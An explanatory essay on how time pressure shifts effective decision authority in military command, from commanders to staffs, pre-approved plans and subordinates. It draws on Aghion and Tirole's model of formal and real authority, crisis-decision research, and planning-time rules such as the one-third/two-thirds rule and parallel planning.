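# How time pressure moves authority to pre-approved plans and their planners

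## Commanders, staffs, plans and the time to decide

Armed forces give commanders the right to decide and leave most of the preparation to others. With enough time, a commander can question what the others have prepared, send it back or reject it. When a decision is needed faster than anyone can think it through, the commander may do little more than approve something that already exists, such as a staff officer's proposal from an hour ago, a war plan from years ago or, more recently, the output of a computer program.

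### Who commands and who prepares

A commander is a person with the legal right to give orders to a particular body of troops. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on how commanders direct forces, states that only an individual can hold command, not a headquarters or a group, and that this person alone is responsible for what the unit does or fails to do. Commanders may delegate part of their authority to a deputy, a subordinate commander or a staff officer. They cannot delegate the responsibility, so they may have to answer for a choice that somebody else made in practice.

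Armies arrange their commanders in levels, each answering to the one above. Names and sizes vary between countries and periods, and the ones given here are typical of the U.S. Army.

| Level | Usual commander | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Corps | Lieutenant general | Two or more divisions |
| Division | Major general | 10,000 or more soldiers |
| Brigade | Colonel | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| Battalion | Lieutenant colonel | 500 to 1,000 |
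| Company | Captain | 100 to 200 |
| Platoon | Lieutenant | 20 to 50 |

From battalion upwards, the commander has a staff, who do not command troops themselves. They collect reports, estimate what the enemy may do, calculate march times and fuel, and write the orders. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Military Planning*, an article whose author also wrote the Australian Defence Force's 2024 planning doctrine (its official planning guidance), outlines how staffs grew. In the eighteenth century, the French army allowed a division three staff officers. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, Prussian reformers gave the commander's adviser a recognised right to take part in command up to the point where the commander decided. Officially, staffs still propose and commanders decide.

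General Matthew Ridgway's account of taking over the Eighth Army in Korea shows how a commander with some time to decide can use his staff. His predecessor died in a jeep accident on 23 December 1950, and Ridgway, then in Virginia, worked out what he would do on arrival. As the U.S. Army retells it from his memoirs, he would hear General MacArthur's estimate, take command, get the staff's appraisal, and then visit each commander in his own battle area before deciding whether to hold or attack. He meant to use the staff's appraisal as one of several sources and to check it against what he saw himself.

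Sources disagree on how much the staff should propose. In *What Are My Options?* (2024), published on the military website From the Green Notebook, a battalion commander reduces a commander's work to setting requirements, assigning resources and accepting the risk left by any gap between the two. He wants staff officers to speak in options so that the commander has something to weigh. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Military Planning* argues that the commander sizes up the problem first, largely from experience, and that most of the staff's work begins after the decision, when somebody has to turn an idea into detailed instructions. It warns against teaching a process in which the staff leads and the commander only attends briefings, makes a few comments and approves. Both articles leave the decision to the commander, but they differ on how much of the thinking should be finished by then.

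### Plans and orders

A plan describes how a force would carry out a task, and an order directs the force to do it. As Civil Air Patrol, the civilian auxiliary of the U.S. Air Force, uses the terms, an operations plan becomes an operation order when the commander sets a time for execution and authorises the mission. The plan may already be complete by then, so the commander may add only the time and a signature.

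Much happens before the signature. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a 1997 manual that later ones have replaced, lays out the sequence:

1. The headquarters receives a mission.
2. The staff analyses the mission.
3. The staff develops courses of action. A course of action is one candidate way of carrying out the mission, worked out far enough for someone to compare or approve it.
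4. The staff analyses each course of action.
5. The staff compares them.
6. The commander approves one.
7. The staff writes the order.

Along the way the headquarters sends out warning orders, preliminary notices that let subordinates start preparing before the full order exists.

The commander approves a plan at the sixth of the seven steps. A commander who gave firm guidance at the second step may then be shown a plan built on their own idea, and can approve it in seconds without giving up any authority, while one who was absent until the sixth step chooses among options that others wrote. *Military Decision-Making Process*, a U.S. Army handbook on these steps, therefore treats the commander's involvement as necessary for the process to work at all.

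Staffs do not always do their part either. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) draws on several major exercises and finds that staff processes often fail to supply the information the commander needs for a decision. The Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* finds that division staffs struggle to man their planning cells and to understand what each cell is for. These observations come from American training, but they are a reason to treat the seven-step diagram as an ideal.

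### Formal and effective authority

Most of what follows depends on a distinction the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) draw in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* between the right to decide and actual control over what is decided. They call this control "real authority"; the term used here is "effective authority."

**Formal authority** is the recognised right to make a decision. A brigade commander has formal authority over tonight's attack because the brigade may not attack without the commander's approval.

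**Effective authority** is actual control over what is decided, regardless of who has the right to decide. If the operations officer brings the commander one finished plan ten minutes before the deadline, and the commander signs it because there is no other, the operations officer had most of the effective authority.

A superior can hold formal authority while a subordinate who knows more holds real authority. Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows much less will usually hold back for fear of picking something worse, provided that the two want broadly similar things. Their examples are civilian: top executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, or a president who really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. An outsider who sees only the signature cannot tell whether the superior agreed with the proposal or had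 no means of judging it. The further claim that haste shifts even more authority to whoever prepared the proposal needs its own argument.

Two more terms concern time.

The **decision window** is the time between learning that a choice is needed and the last moment when the choice still matters. If a patrol spots enemy vehicles an hour's drive from a bridge, the force has an hour to stop them from crossing.

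**Tempo** is how fast a force decides and acts compared with its opponent. A battalion that can change its orders every two hours has a high tempo against an enemy that needs four hours, and a low tempo against an enemy that needs one.

### The time budget

A decision window looks longer than it is, because most of it goes on things other than deciding. Someone has to make out what is happening and report it. Once the commander has chosen, the order has to reach the troops, and they have to carry it out. What remains is the time for thought:

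**time to deliberate = decision window − (time to detect + time to report + time to transmit the order + time to carry it out)**

The window opens when anyone in the force first learns that a choice may be needed, which can be well before the commander hears of it. For this calculation, it closes when the action must be complete, because an order can arrive in time and still take effect too late.

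In the bridge example, the window is 60 minutes, and detection takes no time because the patrol sees the vehicles plainly. The report takes 15 minutes to pass through company and battalion to the brigade commander, an order takes 10 minutes to come back down, and the engineers take 25 minutes to lay their charges and destroy the bridge. Those steps use 50 minutes, so the commander has 10 minutes to decide, from the report's arrival at minute 15 until the order must leave at minute 25.

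The headquarters also has only ten minutes in total. If the staff spends six of them plotting the report on a map and preparing a briefing, the commander gets four. If three such reports arrive together, the commander has a little over three minutes for each, even without a briefing. Armies often use the one-third/two-thirds rule to divide planning time between a headquarters and its subordinates, but it helps little when there is so little time to divide. The U.S. Army acknowledges that no single person can keep up with the number of decisions that combat requires.

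Small changes in the other terms greatly change the time left for thought. If reporting, transmission and execution each take a fifth longer than expected, they use up all 60 minutes. Halving the reporting time raises the time for thought from 10 minutes to 17 and a half. Faster communications can therefore help deliberation more than faster thinking does, as long as the time saved is not used for something else.

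Napoleon made a similar calculation at Austerlitz in December 1805. He had given up the Pratzen Heights to tempt the Russian and Austrian armies into attacking his right, and had hidden two divisions under Marshal Soult within reach of the high ground. According to the U.S. Army's account, he asked Soult at 8:45 a.m. how long the divisions would need to reach the top. Soult said less than 20 minutes. Napoleon decided to wait another quarter of an hour and gave the order at nine. Soult had taken the heights by 9:30.

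Almost every term in the time budget favoured Napoleon at Austerlitz. He could see most of the enemy force from his hilltop command post, as few later commanders could, so reporting on the centre took almost no time. Soult was close enough to answer a question, so transmission took none. Because Napoleon knew how long the attack would take to carry out, he could wait a quarter of an hour while the enemy moved further out of position. He had already chosen the ground and planned the attack, so he only had to decide when to launch it.

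### Where the decision goes when time runs short

If the window at the bridge shrinks to 45 minutes and the other items still take 50, the brigade commander is five minutes short and cannot make up that time by thinking harder. Either the window closes without a decision, or the decision moves to one of five other places, which the rest of the text examines.

It can go **up**, to a superior. This helps only if the superior already knows the situation. A division commander watching the bridge through an aircraft's camera can order the demolition without waiting for the patrol's report. Otherwise, referring the matter upwards adds another level that the report must pass through. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, had another objection. In a passage quoted by the U.S. Army, he said he thought the gain from constant personal intervention was largely illusory,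 because the commander takes on other people's tasks until there are too many to perform.

Authority can move **down**, to the person on the spot. If the officer at the bridge decides, there is no need for the 15 minutes of reporting or the 10 of transmission, and 20 of the 45 minutes are free for thought. Sometimes distance forces this. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, as the U.S. Army's *Operations* (2022) recounts, Lieutenant Commander Clarence McClusky's dive bombers reached their assigned position and found no enemy. He could not radio his carrier for orders. Though low on fuel, he kept searching, followed a Japanese destroyer to the main fleet and attacked. Under an Australian manual of 1970, which *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Military Planning* reprints in part, a subordinate may not depart from an order while there is time to ask and wait for a reply without losing an opportunity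 or endangering the force. Once that time is gone, the subordinate may depart from the order because of facts the superior could not have known, and is to blame for any failure that results from not doing so when the need was clear.

A decision can also move sideways, to the staff. If the window is 52 minutes and the commander has only two of them, that is enough time to approve a recommendation but not to work out an alternative. The commander keeps the formal authority and the responsibility, but whoever drafted the recommendation has most of the effective authority. With a 45-minute window, even instant approval comes too late unless the staff began preparing before the report arrived.

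The fourth place authority can move is to **earlier planners**. Civil Air Patrol describes a contingency plan as instructions to carry out when an anticipated situation arises. Suppose the engineers laid their charges last week under such a plan and agreed on a code word. Transmitting the order now takes perhaps 2 minutes, and executing it takes 5. Even in the 45-minute window, the commander has 23 minutes to deliberate, more than twice the original allowance. But the commander spends those minutes mainly deciding whether and when to use the plan. The planners have already decided which bridge to destroy, how to destroy it, and what happens to the friendly troops on the far bank, without knowing what conditions would be this afternoon.

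Finally, the decision can be built into an **automatic device**. A mine on the approach road explodes under any vehicle that presses hard enough on it, without a report or an order. The person who buried it made the only decision, possibly weeks earlier and with a different vehicle in mind. A prepared plan still requires someone to say the code word, whereas a mine can explode under an ambulance because nobody is at the bridge to identify it.

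## Why haste can move authority, and to whom

A short decision window does not by itself take a decision away from anyone. The claim that haste moves effective authority rests on three premises:

1. The window is shorter than the deliberation that the choice needs.
2. Whatever nobody can work out within the window has to come from something that already exists: a plan, a rule, a subordinate's judgement or the leader's own intuition.
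3. Somebody other than the formal decider settled most of that content earlier.

If all three hold, effective authority over the content passes to whoever settled it, even though the formal decider still signs and may still choose the timing. If any of the three fails, authority may stay where it was or go to somebody who planned nothing.

### Whether the deadline is real

At the bridge, the speed of the enemy vehicles sets a deadline that nobody in the brigade can dispute, but other deadlines are open to argument. In a 1993 review of crisis research, reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008), Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin treat time pressure as partly a product of debate among the people deciding. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of their examples, President Kennedy and others on his committee saw the Soviet missile sites as a serious strategic threat that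 justified a quick response. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, remarked early on that it made little difference whether a Soviet missile came from Cuba or from Moscow. If McNamara's view had prevailed, 't Hart and his colleagues suggest, the United States might have deliberately chosen not to act, and would then have faced much less of a deadline. Whoever persuades the others that time is short influences the decision before anyone proposes a course of action.

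A subordinate can also create haste by reporting late. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who favours a project that the superior would reject if she understood it. By holding the proposal back, he leaves her less time to examine it and lowers the chance that she overrules him. They add that a superior may read lateness as a warning and look harder, but they do not model how the two effects combine. A staff that finishes its briefing ten minutes before the deadline because it is tired has much the same effect on the commander as one that delays deliberately.

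### Improvising when no plan fits

People under pressure sometimes invent new solutions. When an explosion crippled the Apollo 13 spacecraft on its way to the moon in 1970, the flight managers on the ground still hoped for a landing, while the astronauts, who had felt the jolt, took the damage more seriously. As 't Hart and colleagues retell it, ground control gradually gave up its command of the flight, and controllers and crew used what they already knew to work out a return that no planner had written in advance.

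Where there is no plan, authority tends to go to whoever is nearest. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, the masters of ships in the area started the rescue on their own initiative, and the master of the largest vessel coordinated it. By the time politicians and officials had assembled a policy centre, they could only follow the reports, deal with the press and hold back the crowd of volunteers. A commander who has no plan because they distrust ready-made ones may therefore still lose the decision, though to someone at the scene rather than to a planner.

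A leader's intuition, like a plan, exists before the decision, but it belongs to the leader. When judging who made a decision, it is therefore better to count only earlier guidance that is specific to the choice at hand, such as which bridge, route or target to choose. Suppose a brigade commander recognises a feint from long experience and orders the reserve to stay put. If general training counted, that decision would belong to the instructors who taught the commander twenty years ago. Every decision would then belong to somebody's teachers, and the claim that haste moves authority would be empty.

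### A shift in time or a shift of person

Even with a real deadline and a ready plan, whether authority moves to someone else depends on who shaped the plan. At Austerlitz, Napoleon had made the earlier choices himself, so he kept the authority and had only decided sooner. A general who took over the army that morning and gave the same order would have been following Napoleon's plan.

| | The formal decider settled the content | Somebody else settled the content |
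|---|---|---|
| **Before the window opened** | Shift in time only: a commander uses the demolition plan that they shaped last week | Shift in time and of person: a new commander inherits the plan |
| **Inside the window** | No shift: the commander works out what to do | Shift of person only: the operations officer works it out and the commander signs |

When a commander makes a decision in advance, they have less information and may later regret what they approved, but no one else has taken charge. It is harder to tell whether authority has moved to the staff when, as commonly happens, the commander wrote the purpose of the plan and the staff wrote the rest. Each decided part of the content, so it makes little sense to ask who decided the whole plan.

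A more useful test is counterfactual: **would a different judgement by the formal decider have changed the outcome, at a cost they could bear?**

The test applies to each part of a decision separately. At the bridge with its charges already in place, a commander who thinks the demolition premature can withhold the code word, and so passes the test on whether and when to destroy the bridge. But a commander who would have preferred to mine another bridge, two miles upstream, fails the test on which bridge to destroy, because there are no charges there and no time to lay any.

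The condition about the burden of refusing is needed because refusal is nearly always possible in some sense. Aghion and Tirole analyse a related arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. A subordinate may start a project without asking, and the superior may stop it afterwards, but stopping it is a burden to her. She steps in only when her stake in the matter outweighs that burden, and otherwise lets the project run even if she knows of a better one. The same officer can therefore have effective authority to stop a ruinous mistake but not a mediocre plan that is already under way.

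Counting how often a commander overrules the staff is a poor substitute for the test. Aghion and Tirole suggest this count as one measure of real authority, but they warn that subordinates censor themselves. A staff that knows its commander dislikes night attacks will stop proposing them. The commander then approves every plan unchanged but still passes the test, because a commander with different tastes would have received different plans. Commanders have this influence only if the staff knew their judgement when drafting the plans. A commander who knows too little to form any judgement has only a blind veto.

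### Why an informed superior would sign without checking

A commander need not be weak or lazy for this to happen. Aghion and Tirole use a model to derive the superior's reluctance to overrule and to identify what makes unread approvals more common.

A superior employs a subordinate to find and carry out one project. There are at least three candidates, which look identical at first. At least one would be so bad for the superior, and at least one so bad for the subordinate, that neither is willing to choose at random. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, measures how well his choice serves her interests.

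Both then look into the candidates. With probability *E* the superior learns what every project is worth, and with probability *e* the subordinate does. A higher probability takes more effort. There are three possible results:

- With probability *E*, the superior is informed. She picks her own favourite, whatever he recommends.
- With probability *(1 − E)e*, only the subordinate is informed. He proposes his favourite and she approves it, since *αB* is better than nothing. He has the real authority.
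- With probability *(1 − E)(1 − e)*, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

Before subtracting the cost of her effort, the superior can therefore expect

**EB + (1 − E)eαB**

Suppose *α* is 0.7 and *e* is 0.9. A superior with time to study, whose *E* is 0.8, leaves the choice to her subordinate in 18 per cent of cases and expects 0.93*B*. If pressure cuts her *E* to 0.2 and her subordinate works as hard as before, he makes the choice in 72 per cent of cases and she expects 0.70*B*. She loses about a quarter of the expected value and most of her control, even though the rule about who decides has not changed.

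How much the superior checks depends on how much she gains from checking. If she signs whatever arrives, she already gets *αeB* on average, so being informed adds only *(1 − αe)B*. She therefore has less reason to check when her staff are better and more trustworthy. The subordinate's research, in turn, benefits him only when she is uninformed, so he has less reason to find anything out if she examines everything.

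This second effect matters when a superior is overloaded. The more subordinates she has, the less attention she can give to checking each one, and the more real authority each gains. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an organisation does best when its head is somewhat overloaded, because a busy superior can credibly promise not to interfere. Her subordinates then work harder, which can improve their proposals even as she loses control.

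For **urgency**, they change the order of events. The superior begins to investigate only when the proposal arrives, and the project is worth something for every unit of time from its start until a fixed end date. Each minute of study therefore uses up a minute of benefit. If one ignores the discounting of later benefits, she should stop studying and sign when

**α = (1 − α) × h × time remaining**

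where *h* is the chance per minute that she finds the answer. The left side is what a further minute of delay costs her, as a fraction of the best project's value per minute. The right side is what she can expect to gain from it.

Suppose that *α* is 0.75 and that each minute gives her a 10 per cent chance of finding the answer. The two sides are equal when 30 minutes remain. With an hour to go, she studies the proposal for half an hour. With 45 minutes, she studies it for 15 and has nearly a four in five chance of understanding it before she signs. With 30 minutes or less, she signs at once. If she trusts the proposal more, she stops studying earlier. When *α* is 0.9, she signs at once if 90 minutes or less remain.

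Many military deadlines differ from this. An order to blow the bridge may be worth just as much at minute 24 as at minute 16, and nothing at minute 26. A commander in that position loses nothing by studying until the last moment, but is limited by how much they can learn by then. Haste still favours the staff, though for a simpler reason than in the model.

Aghion and Tirole also suggest two ways a superior can avoid approving proposals blindly. If she starts looking into a matter while the subordinate is still working on it, she has a better chance of being informed in time. They compare a superior who waits to the outside members of a thesis jury, who first see the thesis when it is too late to do anything except accept it. If some proposals would be worse than doing nothing, an uninformed superior can also refuse to sign until the subordinate shows that his is not one of them. This works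 only if he has evidence she can verify on the spot, because otherwise she still has to take his word.

The model is an argument about incentives, with examples from companies. Aghion and Tirole concede that systematic evidence on real authority is scarce, largely because real authority is hard to measure.

### Evidence that authority moves upwards

Most research on crises started from the seemingly opposite claim that under pressure decisions move up, towards the head of the organisation. The psychologists Driskell and Salas call this one of the most frequently cited propositions in the literature on organisations.

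Charles Hermann gave an early version in a 1963 article, which Boin also reprints. Hermann defined a crisis as an unexpected situation that threatens something the organisation values highly and leaves little time to respond. He proposed that a crisis leads to a "contraction of authority", meaning that decisions move to a higher level, fewer people take part in them, or the same people have to make more of them.

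Hermann drew his evidence from other people's work. Dean Pruitt had found that in the U.S. State Department, the more dangerous a problem was to American objectives, the higher the rank of the official who had to sign. He also found that officials consulted fewer people as time pressure grew. Both results were statistically significant. Hermann described the cases and experiments he collected as illustrative, not conclusive, and he reported contrary findings, including a set of small-group experiments in which stress reduced friction between members. Hermann suggested that leaders may delegate under mild stress and centralise under acute stress.

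The rank of the person who signs a decision measures only formal authority. Hermann's third kind of contraction, more decisions for the same few people, is also the overload that Aghion and Tirole associate with approving proposals unread. Hermann also expected the heads of an organisation in crisis to use fewer channels of information, and those channels to carry too much. So the two claims can both be true of the same headquarters at the same time. Someone more senior signs, with less time for each decision, and subordinates supply the content.

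*Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* gives some support to this reading, though it covers only the American side of a single war. Presidents had most power in setting the agenda, in choosing among options and in crises generally, while bargaining among government departments best explained how officials formulated the options. This division of labour is what we would expect from the argument about haste.

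In the other much-cited work, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations react to threat in similar ways. They take in less information, control moves into fewer hands, and behaviour falls back on what is best rehearsed. If that is right, it supports the premise that people under pressure draw on what already exists. But Staw and his colleagues drew on earlier research and collected no new data. They also wrote about threat, not haste. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied a company that was cutting jobs, describe a threat in this sense as an outside event from which people expect harm to their vital interests. A firm in slow decline can face such a threat and still have months to think.

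Later work has settled less than the number of citations suggests. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of research on threat and rigidity. They found that the theory is popular but has developed little, and that studies using it often stray from its assumptions and core arguments. They call for research on which threats produce rigid responses, and under what conditions. Even within a small team, it remained unclear who gains control. In *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, Xue (2022) proposed two competing hypotheses, that power gathers around the leader or that it gathers around the expert.

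### Evidence that it moves down, or nowhere

't Hart and colleagues accept that centralisation is common, especially in the international crises that researchers had concentrated on. But they object that those researchers focused on presidents and cabinets and paid too little attention to the people carrying out the response. They also look at riots, hostage-takings, disasters and accidents, and describe seven other patterns. Authority may move down informally or by prior arrangement. Agencies may compete so hard that no centre is in control. Leaders may choose not to make a decision, freeze, or insist that the problem belongs to another department. The people on the spot may act because events leave them no alternative.

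Time pressure at the scene explains some of the downward movement of authority. In the early 1980s, a Dutch police force that needed reinforcements for a riot was supposed to send its request through the mayor to the provincial governor, who decided after consulting the Home Office. This procedure was too slow to be usable, so police commanders called one another directly and received formal permission later. The governor still had the formal right to decide but, on the counterfactual test, no longer made the decision, because the reinforcements were already in the street by the time a refusal could have arrived.

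Overload at the top explains more of the shift in authority. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the Soviet Union threatened to intervene to save an encircled Egyptian army. President Nixon was absorbed by the Watergate scandal and left much of the crisis to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. When Kissinger hinted at raising the alert level of American forces, including nuclear forces, Nixon quickly agreed. Nixon comes close to the model's superior with a low *E*, though the episode does not prove that he would have chosen differently with more time.

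Some leaders give the decision away on purpose. In 1985, 39 people died at the Heysel stadium in Brussels when English football supporters attacked Italian ones before a European final. The Belgian interior minister, who was at his apartment, let the officials at the stadium decide whether the match should go ahead because they could judge better, and he promised to take responsibility for their decision. The press and parliament criticised him for indifference. But he had openly delegated the choice while keeping formal responsibility, which is more candid than signing a proposal one has not understood.

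'T Hart and his colleagues selected their cases to show that centralisation has alternatives, so we cannot infer from the cases how common each pattern is. They predict that under severe time pressure, an organisation with a strict hierarchy will try to centralise further, while one used to looser project work will let decisions move informally to lower levels or avoid making them. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

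Deciding quickly may not require less thought. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Kathleen Eisenhardt (1989) studied eight microcomputer firms, mainly by interviewing their executives. The teams that decided quickly used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives, often several at once. They also tended to have an experienced adviser whom the chief executive consulted early. When a team could not agree, the chief executive and the manager most concerned made the choice.

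Eight firms are a small sample, and executives' memories of their own decisions are imperfect evidence. The decisions were also much slower than those on the bridge, as even the fast ones took weeks or months. But the fast teams' method carries over. They constantly tracked current figures on orders, stock and cash, so when a choice came up they already knew most of what they needed. They had done much of their deliberation earlier, but the same people deliberated and decided.

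## Sharing out planning time: the one-third/two-thirds rule and parallel planning

A headquarters that plans for too long uses up hours that its subordinates needed. If a brigade has a day to prepare an attack and its staff spends 23 hours on the order, the battalions, companies and platoons must share the remaining hour. If they cannot work something out in that hour, they must take it from the brigade's order or a drill, or improvise once the attack has begun. How a chain of command divides its time therefore does much to determine who makes which decisions.

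### The rule and its arithmetic

Under the **one-third/two-thirds rule**, a headquarters uses at most a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest for its subordinates to plan, rehearse and get ready to move. The U.S. Army still teaches the rule. In *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, written for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, Perez (2025) tells leaders to follow it as far as they can, even when the deadline is only hours away. The Center collects experience from exercises and operations and passes it on to units.

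The origin of the fraction is unclear. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, quotes the Army's 1997 staff manual on the need to allocate time early and balance detailed planning against immediate action. This explains why a headquarters should limit its own planning time, but not why the limit should be a third. Three captains, Hilliard, Krippel and Moore, treated the rule as common knowledge in their chapter on planning time in the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Decisive Action Training Environment at the National Training Center, Volume IV* (2016). None of these writers derives the rule from data. Coffman (2018), in *The Major’s Guide to Hurting Soldiers*, considers it a rule for short-notice planning only and proposes a different split.

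The fraction matters because it compounds, with each level applying it to the time left by the level above. Suppose a corps learns of an operation 72 hours before it starts, and each headquarters begins planning only when it receives the finished order from above. The table shows what happens if every level takes a third of the time it receives, and if every level takes half.

| Headquarters | Takes a third | Leaves | Takes half | Leaves |
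|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corps | 24 h | 48 h | 36 h | 36 h |
| Division | 16 h | 32 h | 18 h | 18 h |
| Brigade | 10.7 h | 21.3 h | 9 h | 9 h |
| Battalion | 7.1 h | 14.2 h | 4.5 h | 4.5 h |
| Company | 4.7 h | 9.5 h | 2.25 h | 2.25 h |

If each headquarters takes a third of the time it receives, the platoon gets 72 × (2/3)⁵ hours, or about nine and a half. If each takes half, the platoon gets 72 × (1/2)⁵ hours, or two and a quarter. Even when everyone obeys the rule, then, the platoon leader gets only 13 per cent of the time that the corps had. Taking half gives corps and division more planning time, but brigade, battalion and company each get less than they would under the rule, because they take a larger share of a much smaller remainder.

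Some hours are also more useful than others. If the mission reaches the corps at six on Monday morning for an attack at six on Thursday, a platoon leader under the rule gets the company's order at about half past eight on Wednesday evening. If every level takes half, the order arrives at a quarter to four on Thursday morning. Hilliard and his co-authors found that battalions that did rehearse often did so in poor light, and they think a bad rehearsal in the dark can do more harm than no rehearsal. They advise staffs to put sunset on the planning timeline, along with higher headquarters' meetings and the enemy's expected movements.

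Each headquarters must also divide its own share of the time. Pitts, a retired colonel who observed and coached units in training, cites the Army's planning manual as allotting 30 per cent to analysing the mission and 20 per cent to developing courses of action. For the battalion in the table, that means a little over two hours to understand the problem and just under an hour and a half to devise a solution. He thinks staffs tend to go straight to the solution.

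### What an overrun costs further down

Suppose the corps spends an hour too long on planning. If each of the four headquarters between it and the platoon still uses only a third of the time it receives, each absorbs part of the loss, and the platoon loses (2/3)⁴ of an hour, or about 12 minutes. If the battalion overruns by an hour instead, the platoon loses 40 minutes, because only the company can absorb any of it.

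This calculation is generous because it assumes every staff can finish its work in less time than planned. If each staff needs its full allotment, the platoon loses the whole hour, and an overrun of nine and a half hours anywhere in the chain leaves it no time.

A platoon leader who loses planning time also loses choices. Suppose it takes three hours to examine a route on the ground, an hour to write and give the platoon's order, and two hours to rehearse. With nine and a half hours, the platoon leader can examine two routes and pick the better one. If a superior headquarters runs three hours late, the platoon leader can examine only one. With two and a quarter hours, the platoon leader can't examine any, and the platoon follows the line on the company's map. The platoon leader still has the right to choose a route, but whoever drew that line, possibly just to show the general direction,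 has in effect chosen it. The lack of time has moved effective authority up to people who didn't ask for it and may not know they have it.

If the superior's order lacks detail as well as arriving late, authority moves down to subordinates instead. Pitts describes an airborne infantry battalion at Hohenfels, a training area in Germany, that was about to attack a town at night with four companies using the same road. At the end of the rehearsal, one company commander asked in what order they would enter the town. The battalion's senior officers, who had not thought of it, made up an answer and left. The four company commanders stayed behind and divided the objective among themselves. The battalion commander kept formal authority over the plan, but the company commanders had finished it without telling anyone above them.

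Pitts suggests a way to divide planning that would prevent some of this. If the ground between two points on the map concerns only one subordinate, the superior should assign it to that subordinate and let them plan how to use it. If two subordinates could get in each other's way, the superior has to say who will be where, and when. A headquarters that divides planning this way writes less, finishes sooner, and lets the platoon leader choose the route.

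A superior can also write too little. Pitts watched a British tank force whose commander issued only his intent, a short statement of purpose and desired result that guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. Both tank companies attacked hard and within the intent, but they didn't support each other, and the enemy defeated them one after the other.

### Warning orders and parallel planning

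In the table, nobody starts work until the finished order arrives. In practice, armies try to avoid this wait by **parallel planning**, in which several levels of command plan the same operation at the same time. Warning orders make this possible, and the diagram of the planning process in the U.S. Army's 1997 staff manual includes three of them.

The first warning order goes out when the mission arrives, and may contain little more than the kind of task, the general area and the earliest time of movement. The second follows the analysis of the mission and adds the commander's updated understanding of the task. The third follows the commander's approval of a course of action, so that subordinates can work from the outline while the staff writes the full order.

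Parallel planning can give the lowest units much more time. Suppose that in the 72-hour case every headquarters below corps has planned ahead from the warning orders and needs only three hours to finish its plan after receiving the order from above. The corps issues its order at hour 24, the division at hour 27, the brigade at hour 30, the battalion at hour 33 and the company at hour 36. The platoon then has 36 hours instead of nine and a half, and the corps still has its full 24 hours to plan. If the first warning order reached the platoon quickly, the platoon will also have spent the previous day servicing vehicles and drawing ammunition.

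The drawback is that everyone below the corps has been working on a plan that the corps commander had not yet approved. If the commander rejects it at hour 24, the staffs at four lower levels have to discard drafts they would not have started if they had waited for the order.

A draft plan is easier to change than a movement already under way. Suppose the second warning order goes out at hour 8 and gives the north as the probable direction of the attack. Supply lorries set off north at once from a road junction, with ten hours' driving ahead of them. If the attack is switched to the south an hour later, the lorries lose two hours, one driving north and one returning to the junction. They lose ten hours if the switch comes at hour 13, and twenty if it comes at hour 18, when they arrive.

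If the corps commander meets the staff to approve a course of action at hour 20, only 52 hours remain before the attack. A commander who thinks the north would be a disaster can still refuse it, but one who thinks the south only somewhat better will probably accept the north, because turning the lorries round would take most of a day. By the counterfactual test, the commander can still avoid a terrible choice but has lost control over which of two tolerable ones to make. Much of that control went to the staff officer who wrote "probably north" twelve hours earlier.

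Commanders can limit this effect without giving up parallel planning. They can read the second warning order before it goes out, so that they can make changes at hour 8, before subordinates have acted on it. They can also start with preparations that help under any plan, such as refuelling, repairs and sleep, and hold back movements that commit the force to one direction. Marking which parts of a warning order are firm and which are provisional helps too, although lorries sent out on a provisional instruction use as much fuel as those sent out on a firm one.

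The U.S. Army's observers of division exercises find that, long before any fighting starts, divisions gather their whole staff to write one order that covers the entire conflict, or at least several of its phases. When planners ask what their cell should do after publishing that order, the observers tell them to keep planning throughout the operation while another group of staff officers refines the existing plan day by day.

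### Planning together

In parallel planning, each level writes its own plan from whatever the level above has announced. In **collaborative planning**, subordinate commanders help make the superior's plan and take part in the decision, so they hear the reasons for it directly and can object before it becomes an order.

Hilliard and his co-authors recommend collaborative planning for companies at the National Training Center, the U.S. Army's desert training area in California, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force. They claim that it yields a full order in a fraction of the time that parallel planning takes. Their example is Comanche Company, whose leaders had divided the work in advance:

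- After hearing the battalion's order, the company commander gathered the platoon leaders, the artillery adviser, the second-in-command and the senior sergeant to make a tentative plan.
- They went out to look at the ground, and worked out there how the company would move.
- They met again, compared what they had seen and completed the plan.
- Each of them then wrote and briefed one part of the order. A platoon leader took the terrain and the enemy. The commander took the mission, its purpose and the overall concept. Each platoon leader planned the movements of his own platoon, and the second-in-command and senior sergeant covered supply.

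According to the captains, the company had practised by issuing six company orders before it reached the training centre, and each platoon leader had prepared four platoon orders before that. The commander had used those exercises to find out who was good at what, and assigned the parts accordingly.

Subordinates write most of such an order, but the commander has more control over it than one who signs a finished document, because he sits with the writers and can correct a paragraph while it is still a draft. Aghion and Tirole recommend this early look to superiors who would otherwise approve proposals blindly.

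The drawback is that subordinates give up some of their own time. While a platoon leader writes the enemy paragraph of the company's order, that leader is not planning the platoon's attack, and the platoon trains without its leader. This may be worthwhile in a company, where everyone can meet around one map, but a corps commander who called in every division commander for a day would take a day of planning from each division.

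### One course of action instead of several

A commander can also save time by naming a single course of action, as in the shortened version of the seven-step process. The staff then checks that it can work and fills in the details. If developing and testing each course takes two hours and comparing them takes one, planning with three courses takes seven hours, while planning with one takes only two because there is nothing to compare.

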